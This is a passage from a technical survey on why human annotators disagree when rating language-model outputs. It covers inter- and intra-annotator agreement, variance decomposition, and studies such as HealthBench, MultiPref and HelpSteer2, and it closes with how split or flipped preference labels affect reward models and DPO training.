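The second column of figures includes only the three closest ratings of each response, and the third also leaves out responses on which the annotators still disagreed strongly, so part of the increase comes from discarding disagreement. In all three columns, annotators agree much more on helpfulness than on coherence. Language models rarely write incoherent text now, so nearly all responses probably got similar, high coherence scores, which lowers kappa. This is a likelier explanation than coherence being more subjective than helpfulness.

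In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) had three people rate each of several hundred stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The question for fluency was "How grammatically correct is the text of the story?" To measure agreement, they correlated each annotator's scores with the average of the other two. Among crowd workers, the correlation for fluency was 0.64 for short stories, 0.51 for medium ones and 0.46 for long ones. For relatedness to the title, it was 0.79, 0.74 and 0.61. At all three lengths, the workers agreed slightly less about grammar than about how enjoyable the story was.

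Xie and colleagues repeated the study with university volunteers and new stories. For short stories, the answer depends heavily on the measure. The last column gives the lowest and highest average scores among the seven sources of stories (six models and human writers).

| Quality | Correlation with the other two annotators | All three gave the same score | Average scores of the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
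| Fluency | 0.42 | 39% | 4.27–4.78 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 25% | 3.27–4.73 |
| Relatedness to the title | 0.66 | 26% | 3.38–4.50 |
| Obeying common sense | 0.59 | 26% | 3.15–4.82 |
| Interest | 0.32 | 9% | 2.37–3.37 |

All three volunteers gave the same fluency score to 39 percent of the stories, far more than for any other quality, but the same interest score to only 9 percent. By this measure, agreement was highest on grammar and lowest on taste, as the common view predicts. The correlation for fluency was low partly because the volunteers mostly chose 4 or 5. Xie and colleagues also inspected the crowd workers' ratings and found that some workers were much stricter about grammar than others.

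Translation studies often ask annotators to rate both adequacy (how well the translation keeps the source's meaning) and fluency. In *CoPiT* (Bayarsaikhan, Kim and Chang, 2026), six bilingual annotators per language rated translations from Mongolian into English, Korean and Russian. Krippendorff's alpha for adequacy was between 0.62 and 0.64 in all three languages. For fluency, it was 0.26 in English and 0.27 in Korean, but 0.64 in Russian.

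The spread of quality may again explain part of this pattern. In English and Korean, the translation systems' average scores were further apart for adequacy than for fluency. The reverse was true in Russian, the only language in which alpha was higher for fluency. Bayarsaikhan and colleagues also point to annotators who used different parts of the scale. Between 73 and 81 percent of paired fluency ratings were at most one point apart, so large disagreements were uncommon. The exact coefficients mean little because there were only 12 source sentences. In Korean, for example, alpha for fluency was 0.58 in one batch of ratings and 0.14 in the other.

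There is also recent evidence for the common view. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LoCar*, tested Korean voice assistants for cars, with three annotators judging each item. Korean verb endings show how formal the speaker is being, and a carmaker may require one level of formality throughout. The annotators judged whether responses kept to the required level, and they also judged how well the assistant handled the conversation. A selection of the results, in Fleiss' kappa except for conciseness, which is in alpha:

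| What the annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Keeping to the casual speech level | 0.95 |
| Dealing properly with harmful requests | 0.82 |
| Keeping to the polite speech level | 0.80 |
| Keeping to the formal speech level | 0.65 |
| Suggesting useful next steps | 0.54 |
| Responding well when the user doubts an answer | 0.35 |
| Asking for clarification when needed | 0.33 |
| Conciseness | 0.27 |

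Label frequencies do not explain the order here. All three annotators gave the same verdict on 98 of 101 items for the casual level, but on only 33 of 65 for clarification. Agreement between pairs of annotators was 98 and 67 percent, although the split between "yes" and "no" verdicts was about equally lopsided in the two sets. Unclear instructions do not fully explain the order either. After a first round, Jeong and colleagues traced the disagreement on 696 of 1,908 items mainly to vague definitions, so they discarded the affected items and ran a second round with clearer guidelines. The comparison is limited because the annotators judged different items for different qualities, and some sets were small, with only 31 items in the set on harmful requests.

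### Why some qualities draw more agreement

Annotators agree most when they share a rule that determines the answer. To judge a speech level in Korean, for example, they can look at the verb ending, whose meaning every native speaker has learned. Annotators also share rules for grammaticality, as long as they speak the same variety of the language. In CoLA and in the preposition study, annotators disagreed where their varieties differed or where nobody had told them whether to apply a strict or lenient standard.

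Overall quality has no such rule, because it combines several criteria. Stiennon and colleagues told their annotators to consider whether a summary captures the essence of the post, whether it is clear, accurate and concise, and whether it keeps the post's purpose and style. They listed these roughly in order of importance but added that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". Two annotators can therefore agree on every criterion and still choose differently. Suppose that both give summary A 6 points out of 7 for coverage and 3 for brevity, and give summary B 4 for coverage and 6 for brevity. If $w$ is the weight an annotator puts on coverage, A wins when

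$$6w + 3(1-w) > 4w + 6(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.6.$$

An annotator with a weight of 0.7 prefers A, by 5.1 points to 4.6. One with a weight of 0.5 prefers B, by 5.0 to 4.5. If A were better on both criteria, both annotators would choose it whatever their weights. This helps explain why Stiennon and colleagues found so much more agreement on some pairs than on others. Two summaries by the same well-trained model are likely to have different strengths, while a poor summary may be worse in every respect.

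The same thing happens on a small scale in film reviews. Another task in Tichý and colleagues was to classify review snippets as positive or negative. The snippet "light, cute and forgettable" is labelled "positive" because it came from a favourable review, but two models classified it as negative because they gave more weight to the last word than to the first two.

The number of acceptable answers also affects agreement. Only one speech level satisfies the carmaker's instruction, but an assistant can often continue a conversation in several reasonable ways. In an example from Jeong and colleagues, a driver considering a change of destination asks whether there is anywhere else worth visiting nearby. The assistant asks whether the driver means near the car or near the original destination. One annotator may think this question necessary, while another may think the assistant should have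 suggested a place. Grammar annotation has the same problem when the task is to fix errors rather than spot them. In some of the preposition mismatches, the model and the annotator had proposed different corrections that were both acceptable.

Agreement also tends to be higher when annotators can check their judgement against something, such as a translation's source or a story's title. This may be another reason why agreement was relatively high on adequacy and relatedness. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, had annotators rate the accuracy of summaries from 1 to 7, with a maximum of 5 for any summary that said something absent from the post. An annotator could defend a low score by pointing to the unsupported sentence, which isn't possible when the complaint is that a story is boring.

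However, annotators do not always agree closely on qualities that can be checked in principle. In *HelpSteer2*, they agreed hardly more on correctness than on helpfulness (0.472 against 0.465 in the initial ratings). Checking the facts in a long response takes time and knowledge that annotators may not have. The two agreement figures may also be close because annotators judged helpfulness largely by whether the response seemed correct.

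People can also agree on judgements that involve values. One harmful request in Jeong and colleagues came from a driver looking for a remote mountain on which to abandon a pet dog. Whether an assistant should help is a moral question, but hardly anyone would say yes. The kappa of 0.82 for harmful requests suggests that most of the items were similarly clear-cut, and more controversial requests would presumably have divided the annotators.

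Agreement on grammaticality and agreement on helpfulness therefore differ in degree, and the size of the difference depends on how the question is asked. Ratings of grammar from 1 to 5 depend partly on each annotator's strictness, which divided the crowd workers in the story study. Strictness matters less when annotators choose between two sentences. Warstadt and colleagues give the pair "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?", and strict and lenient annotators alike will choose the first. Questions about helpfulness can also be made narrower. For example, a word limit like the one in the necklace rubric could replace the judgement of conciseness, on which annotators in Jeong and colleagues' study reached an alpha of only 0.27.

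## Where differences between annotators come from

Splitting the variance of the labels into components comes closer to explaining disagreement than an agreement coefficient does, because different causes produce different patterns in the scores. A strict annotator gives low scores to everything, while one who dislikes long answers gives low scores only to those. An annotator who was tired the first time will score some of the same items differently when labeling them again.

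### Four parts of a rating

Let $y_{ijt}$ be the rating that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$. It has an average and four parts that vary:

$$y_{ijt} = \mu + \beta_j + \lambda_i + \gamma_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating over all items and annotators, and $\beta_j$ is how far item $j$'s average is above or below $\mu$. $\lambda_i$ is annotator $i$'s general leniency, $\gamma_{ij}$ is that annotator's particular reaction to item $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose ratings from 1 to 5 average 3.4, and the 356-word necklace answer usually gets 0.4 more. An annotator who is generally generous (+0.5), dislikes long answers (−1.0) and is in a bad mood today (−0.3) will give it a 3.

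If the parts vary independently, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\lambda + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon$$

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) calls the last three parts level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise, terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The individual difference $\delta_{ij}$ in the equation by Chew and colleagues combines the leniency and the reaction. Researchers who regard label variation as information would not call either one noise.

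One round of labelling is enough to estimate leniency, because it shifts all of an annotator's ratings. It is not enough to separate the reaction from the occasion. With one rating per annotator and item, the two always arrive as a sum. In the example the sum is −1.3, and nothing in the data shows how much of that is a dislike of long answers. If the annotator rates the same answer again next month, the dislike will still be there and the mood probably won't. For two annotators $i$ and $k$ and two occasions $t$ and $s$, half the average squared difference gives

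$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(y_{ijt}-y_{kjt})^2\big] = \sigma^2_\lambda+\sigma^2_\gamma+\sigma^2_\varepsilon, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(y_{ijt}-y_{ijs})^2\big] = \sigma^2_\varepsilon$$

For unordered labels, the squared difference is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so the averages are rates of disagreement. Dividing the rate at which annotators disagree with themselves by the rate at which they disagree with each other gives the share of the variance between annotators that comes from the occasion. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it and look more consistent than they are, making the share too low.

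A stable reaction can have causes other than taste. Someone who reads "a bird in a cage that can talk" as describing a talking cage may read it that way every time, and someone who pictures the necklace buyer standing in the shop may do so again on a later occasion. Occasion variance includes both slips and the choices of people who find two responses equally good but pick one because the form requires an answer. Plank lists the annotator's own uncertainty among the sources of plausible variation, so these people have not made an error if they later pick the other response.

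### Labelling the same item twice

Researchers rarely ask annotators to label the same items again. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics publications. They found 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give an item the same label on two occasions. More than half of these concerned machine translation. Two of the 56 compared different intervals between labelling sessions, and both found that annotators were less consistent after longer intervals.

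Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which crowd workers labelled 50 items from each of four datasets twice, two weeks apart. Two of the tasks were to decide whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The other two were to decide whether one statement follows from another (entailment) and whether an expression refers to anything (anaphora); the "it" in "it is raining", for example, does not. Sixteen of the 30 workers who started completed both rounds of all four tasks. The last column of the table applies the division described above to their results.

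| Task | Two annotators agree | One annotator agrees with their earlier label | Share of annotator variance due to the occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

In a study by Abercrombie and colleagues, workers changed about a quarter of their own labels between two rounds, while two different workers disagreed on a third. On these items, most of the apparent disagreement between workers is inconsistency within individual workers. That share would surely be lower on ordinary items, because the study used texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed strongly. Cohen's kappa averaged only 0.04 between workers and 0.23 between a worker's two rounds, so a worker's first-round labels were a poor predictor of other workers'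 labels and of the same worker's second-round labels.

Abercrombie and colleagues found that the stable component of disagreement was largest for entailment, which researchers usually treat as objective. They had expected stable disagreement to mark subjective items and unstable disagreement to mark ambiguous or difficult ones. By that reasoning, judgements of offensiveness should have a large stable component, since they depend on values. Two postdoctoral researchers also sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but their categories did not predict either kind of agreement. Their sorting was unreliable, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, so this was a weak test of the idea.

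There is less evidence on model outputs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One of the answers drew on facts about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent where they had first rated the preferred answer "much better" and 58.6 percent where they had rated it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

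These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so missing information about the user can't explain their changes of mind. The 68 percent is even lower than the 73 to 77 percent agreement between different people in OpenAI's projects. The figures are not quite comparable, because a move from a preference to "about the same" counts as a change here, whereas Stiennon and colleagues left ties out. Still, the result somewhat supports Ghafouri and colleagues' suspicion that part of the preference data does not record settled preferences.

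Annotators seem more consistent when they use a rating scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. But even a one-point difference can matter when preferences are calculated from the gap between two ratings, as in HelpSteer2, because changing either rating by one point turns a tie into a preference.

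Experts also change their minds. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53 percent of the time.

### Physicians grading health answers

The most detailed breakdown of annotator disagreement on model outputs uses HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions, for which physicians graded responses with rubrics. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. These covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one prompt, one response and one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. Since 94 percent of the cases had exactly two graders, a disagreement nearly always means one vote each way.

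Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with one term for the physician and one for the criterion. Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for 2.4 percent of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 percent. Neither term explained the remaining 81.8 percent. When they removed the votes of the seven physicians whose grading stood out most, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Choosing stricter or more lenient physicians would therefore hardly change how often they disagree.

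The residual contains real differences between responses as well as the pattern noise and occasion noise they attribute it to, because the model has no term for the case. If one response tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, physicians may unanimously pass the first and fail the second on the same criterion. This variation goes into the residual even though the physicians agree.

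The published figures are enough to estimate how large this part is. Suppose that a share $q$ of all physicians would mark a case as met. A single verdict on that case then has variance $q(1-q)$, while two physicians disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. The variance within cases is therefore half the rate of pairwise disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas report a rate of 0.22, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, or 61 percent of the total of 0.181. Subtracting the physicians' leniency from it, and the criterion from the variance between cases, gives the following estimates:

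| Source of variance in the verdicts | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.029 | 16% |
| Other differences between cases | 0.042 | 23% |
| Physician's general leniency | 0.004 | 2% |
| Physician's reaction to the case, and the occasion | 0.106 | 58% |

Disagreement is still the largest source of variance, but it accounts for well under 82 percent. The boundaries between the rows are approximate. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician being stricter on some criteria than on others, these differences accounted for about half of the criterion's share, so part of the first row probably belongs in the last one. The last row cannot be divided further because no physician graded the same case twice. Based on the biopsy study, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that 20 to 40 percent of their residual could be occasion noise, but they say the highest priority is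 a repeat study of the physicians to find out.

### Which items divide people

The criterion accounts for 15.8 percent of the variance in whether a response passes, but only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variance in whether physicians disagree on it, depending on the method. Medical specialties hardly differed in how often physicians disagreed on their cases.

Missing information made a clearer difference. A separate group of physicians had recorded the kind of uncertainty in 711 of the prompts. Some had uncertainty that more information could remove, such as missing context or ambiguous phrasing. Others had only medical uncertainty, where the evidence does not settle the matter.

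| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed | Odds of a dispute compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 times |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 times |

Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, probably because physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should admit it. Missing context divides them because each has to guess the patient's situation, much as annotators must imagine the necklace buyer. But the comparison doesn't prove that missing context caused the disputes, because it doesn't hold the criteria constant. Prompts with missing context may also have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the response should have asked for more details. Annotators in the study of Korean voice assistants had trouble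 agreeing on that question too.

Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that this distinction explains only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement, and they conclude that most disagreement would remain even with better prompts. That figure makes the effect look smaller than it is. With two graders, a case is either disputed or not, and even a case with a 28 percent chance of a dispute will usually end in agreement. The chance of a dispute more than doubles, from 13 to 28 percent, but a difference of that size can explain at most a few percent of the variance in a yes-or-no outcome. More graders per case would show more precisely which cases divide physicians.

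Disputes are also more common on borderline responses. Among responses that received "met" verdicts less than half the time, physicians disagreed on 38.5 percent of cases, compared with 1.9 percent where more than 94 percent of verdicts were "met". Part of this pattern is circular, because a disputed case has one "met" and one "not met", which moves the pass rate towards 50 percent. A weaker relationship remained when Borgohain and Mariathas left out the verdicts on the case they were predicting. The pattern makes sense because two physicians with slightly different standards will agree on an excellent answer and on a dangerous one, and disagree only when the answer falls between their thresholds.

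Different kinds of annotators tend to disagree about the same items. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave the same texts and instructions to 165 crowd workers and 13 language models. The crowd workers disagreed more with one another on texts that had divided the three researchers, and so did the models. This overlap suggests that inattention was not the main cause, since lapses in attention would affect different texts in different groups. The researchers attribute the overlap to ambiguity in the texts and instructions, and they found that annotators agreed more after the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions. Ambiguity need not be the only cause. Models learn from human writing, so they might also disagree about a text because people hold opposing views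 on its subject.

It is hard to predict from the text alone which items annotators will disagree on. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disputes from simple features such as response length. Their best model ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, did somewhat better with offensive, hateful and toxic language, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and observed variance. Perfect prediction was not possible because most texts in two of the three datasets had only about four or five ratings, too few to measure their variance precisely.

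Zhang and Çöltekin also point out that variance does not distinguish opposed camps from a general spread of opinion. They measure opposition with an index:

$$\text{Opposition} = 2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

where the three terms are the shares of low, middle and high ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ratings 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and the ratings 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 have the same mean and the same variance. The index is 1 for the first set, where half the annotators are on each side, but only 0.17 for the second, where half of them chose the middle. One text with the maximum score was an April Fools' joke about Donald Trump and fake news, which three annotators found offensive and three did not. Their models often underestimated the opposition on such texts.

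### Reasons behind split preferences

The HealthBench physicians judged one criterion at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked at overall preferences in two datasets that developers use to train reward models. They counted a preference pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

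The 39 percent sounds high, but MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and one dissenter is enough to make a pair diverge. If every annotator independently picked the less popular response 12 percent of the time, all four would agree on

$$0.88^4 + 0.12^4 \approx 0.60$$

of the pairs, and 40 percent would be split. The frequency of splits is therefore compatible with occasional slips. Pairs on which annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions are better evidence of real differences. They make up 11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2.

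Zhang and colleagues read a sample of diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent reasons into ten categories:

| Apparent reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task: the responses follow different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
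| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity: how much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, invented facts or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

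One underspecified task is the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to database software. One response described the server's qualities in the first person, while the other displayed the line where a user would type a command. The user could have wanted either. The categories of disagreement also reflect the prompts in each dataset. Safety refusals are a common source of disagreement in MultiPref, but the HelpSteer2 sample contained none.

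The percentages in each column add up to about 160 because a pair can belong to several categories. A longer response often has more headings and more room for mistakes, so verbosity, format and errors may all apply to the same pair. The researchers assigned the categories by reading the responses, without asking the annotators for their reasons. When three of the researchers categorised the same pairs, their kappa was just under 0.6 in both datasets, which shows that the categories were open to a good deal of interpretation.

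Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from annotator error. Their taxonomy can't establish this, because none of its ten categories covers a careless or accidental choice. The "errors" in the last row are faults in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others may have thought unimportant. They also didn't categorise pairs on which annotators agreed. If those pairs differ in length just as often, length may have had little to do with the disagreements. The table does show that the responses usually differed in ways annotators could disagree about, more often in style than in accuracy.

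### Backgrounds and values

If stable differences between annotators reflect tastes and values, they might follow from age, politics or other traits. Most of the evidence on this concerns offensive language and similar topics, where one would expect values to matter a great deal. Even there, the effects are modest. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten datasets that record who gave each label. They calculated how much of the variance in the labels came from the annotators' recorded traits and how much from the texts. A selection of their results:

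| Judgement | Annotators' traits | Text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 10.6% | 24% | 65% |
| Social acceptability, mostly American annotators | 9.7% | 34% | 57% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 20% | 71% |
| Social bias | 3.1% | 73% | 24% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44% | 55% |
| Social acceptability, volunteers from 87 countries | 0.5% | 51% | 49% |

The toxicity dataset has the highest figure in the first column, and it also records more than demographics, including attitudes and media habits. Traits never explain more than about 15 percent of the differences between people who judged the same text. For comparison, Hu and Collier found that similar traits explained 72 percent of the variance in how Americans reported voting in the 2012 presidential election. The unexplained variation includes individual leniency that the traits do not predict, reactions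 to particular texts, and changes in a person's judgments from one occasion to another.

Their model assumes that a trait shifts an annotator's ratings by the same amount on every text, so it would miss a trait that matters only for certain texts. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) therefore let traits interact with text features, such as the number of hateful words, in four datasets of harmful language. They also gave each annotator a separate term for leniency. Without this term, a model treats 50 labels from a single strict annotator aged 60 as 50 independent pieces of evidence that older people are strict.

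In two of the four datasets, Maurer and colleagues found no trait with a reliable effect of its own. Earlier researchers had reported such effects in one of these datasets, but their model had no term for individual leniency. Some traits mattered in combination. In one dataset, hateful words raised the offensiveness ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In the other, older annotators gave lower hate speech ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. Averaging over each age group would hide this pattern because the two differences cancel out.

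Values explained differences between annotators somewhat better than demographics did. In the third dataset, the importance annotators attached to protecting vulnerable people from harm was the only trait with a reliable effect of its own in both halves of the annotators. But only about half of all the effects Maurer and colleagues found in one group appeared in the other, although the two groups had a similar mix of traits and judged the same texts. In the fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers do little to explain the rating, because someone who wants a comment removed has already judged it harmful.

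The largest study of preferences between language models is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who all work at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two models at once and chose the better one. Their choices were used to rank 28 models for each group of participants. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older.

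Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about nine places on average, so the age groups still agreed on much of the order. Ranks also exaggerate some of the differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close for Petrova and colleagues to tell apart, and a tiny change in preferences can move such a model several places. Age may matter partly because people of different ages talk about different things. Participants chose their own topics, and if younger and older people asked for different things, the rankings would differ even if everyone judged the same answer the same way. To test that, researchers would have to show people of different ages the same pairs of responses.

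## What split judgements do to training data and reward models

When annotators split over a preference pair, the developer has to turn their votes into training data. Suppose 60 percent of people would choose the 53-word necklace answer and 40 percent the 356-word one. What a reward model learns from this pair depends on how many people vote and how the developer uses their votes.

### What a majority vote keeps and discards

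If each annotator independently picks an option with probability $p$, that option wins a vote of three with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

because either all three or exactly two of them must choose it. The table compares the necklace pair with a sentence that 95 percent of people would call ungrammatical.

| Share of people who would choose the option | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
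| 95% (the sentence) | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 60% (the short necklace answer) | 60% | 65% | 68% |

Three votes remove most of the error for the sentence but help little with the necklace pair. Identifying the more popular necklace answer 95 percent of the time would take about 65 annotators. Three annotators would all agree on the necklace pair 28 percent of the time, so the split would often be invisible even in the individual votes.

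Recording only the majority's choice for each pair makes the dataset understate minority preferences. Suppose 1,000 pairs each divide people 60 to 40 between a short and a long answer. With one vote per pair, about 400 labels favour the long answer, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With majority votes of three, about 350 do, and with majority votes of five, about 320. With a very large panel, none would. Extra votes make each label more likely to match what most people want, but they also make the dataset understate how many people want something else.

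The reward model turns these shares into scores. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives the gap between two responses:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is now the share of labels that favour A. For the necklace-like pairs, a model that fits the labels well will have a gap of 0.41 with single votes, 0.61 with three-vote majorities and 0.77 with five-vote majorities. A developer who pays for more votes gets a more decisive reward model, although nobody's opinion has changed.

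### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow Krippendorff in dividing disagreement into random variation and systematic disagreement. The two have different effects on a trained model. If slips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, the share that favours A changes from $p$ to

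$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Reversing 30 percent of labels reduces a 95 percent majority to 68 percent. The majority stays above half as long as the fraction of reversed labels, $\varepsilon$, is below 0.5, so with enough data the model will still score the right response higher. At 30 percent, however, the score gap shrinks from 2.94 to 0.75.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found this pattern in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* when they randomly reversed labels in four public preference datasets. With 30 percent of labels reversed, reward models of up to 7 billion parameters kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50 percent, as the formula implies. This shift has little effect on accuracy, which depends only on which response gets the higher score.

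*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the training labels were arbitrary, and to 0.757 when half were. An arbitrary label is right about half the time, so making half the labels arbitrary is similar to reversing a quarter of them.

Systematic errors do not cancel out. Suppose the shorter answer is correct in a fifth of all pairs, and annotators choose the longer, wrong answer in each of those pairs. Only 20 percent of the labels are wrong, fewer than in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, but every error favours the longer answer. The model can fit every label by learning that longer answers are better, and more labels from the same annotators will reinforce this. A stable preference for detail among some annotators has the same effect, although it isn't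 an error.

Real preference data probably contain much of this patterned disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes noise in such data as typically dependent on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that more data does not always help. They collected preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them labelled by language models. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on a reward model trained on a small starting set, but adding checked pairs did.

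That result alone doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, since pairs that repeat what a model has already learned wouldn't improve it either. But Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels on the pairs that had failed their checks and added those pairs to the training data. The reward models improved at every stage, which would be unlikely if the discarded labels had mostly been right.

### Flipping labels at known rates

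Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it calculates the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a copy of the model frozen before this training, and $\beta$ scales the margin $m$. DPO minimises $-\ln \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. This is the Bradley–Terry rule with the margin in place of the score gap, so a reversed label directly trains the model to write the worse response.

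Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much wrong preference labels harm training for summarisation and chatbot dialogue. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones. A smaller language model wrote pairs of responses, the reward model labelled them, and the researchers reversed a known share of the labels before training the smaller model on them with DPO. They then counted how often the reward model preferred the smaller model's responses after this training to its responses before it.

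Below 30 percent noise, ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45 percent noise, where the win rate was above one half, but did harm at 50 percent, where the labels carried no information.

Gao and colleagues estimate the noise in real preference data at 20 to 40 percent, which would reach the steep part of the curve. If those figures include every mismatch with a reference label, they overstate individual annotators' error rate, because the reference can be wrong too. For example, two annotators who each mislabel 17 percent of pairs will disagree on 28 percent of them. Many datasets may therefore lie on the flatter part of the curve, to the extent that their disagreement comes from mistakes at all.

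The researchers also varied which labels they reversed. In one condition, every pair had the same chance of a flip. In another, flips were more common when the two true scores were close, and in a third, they came from random error added to each score. At the same flip rate, all three did about equal harm, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on the rate rather than the type of noise. But none of the conditions included a consistent bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer, so the conclusion holds only for random noise.

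*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models such errors more closely by making the probability of a flip depend on features of the pair, such as length. Standard DPO deteriorated rapidly as flips became more common, while variants designed for noisy labels were moderately resilient.

### Correcting labels during training

Gao and colleagues tried to deal with flips by dropping pairs whose true scores were close. This did not help with uniform flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It helped with the other two kinds at every noise rate, even when it removed more than half of the data. However, the filter relied on the same reward model that defined the true preferences, and a developer who had that model would not need noisy labels.

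Another approach is to correct the training rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of DPO for labels with a known flip rate $\varepsilon$:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

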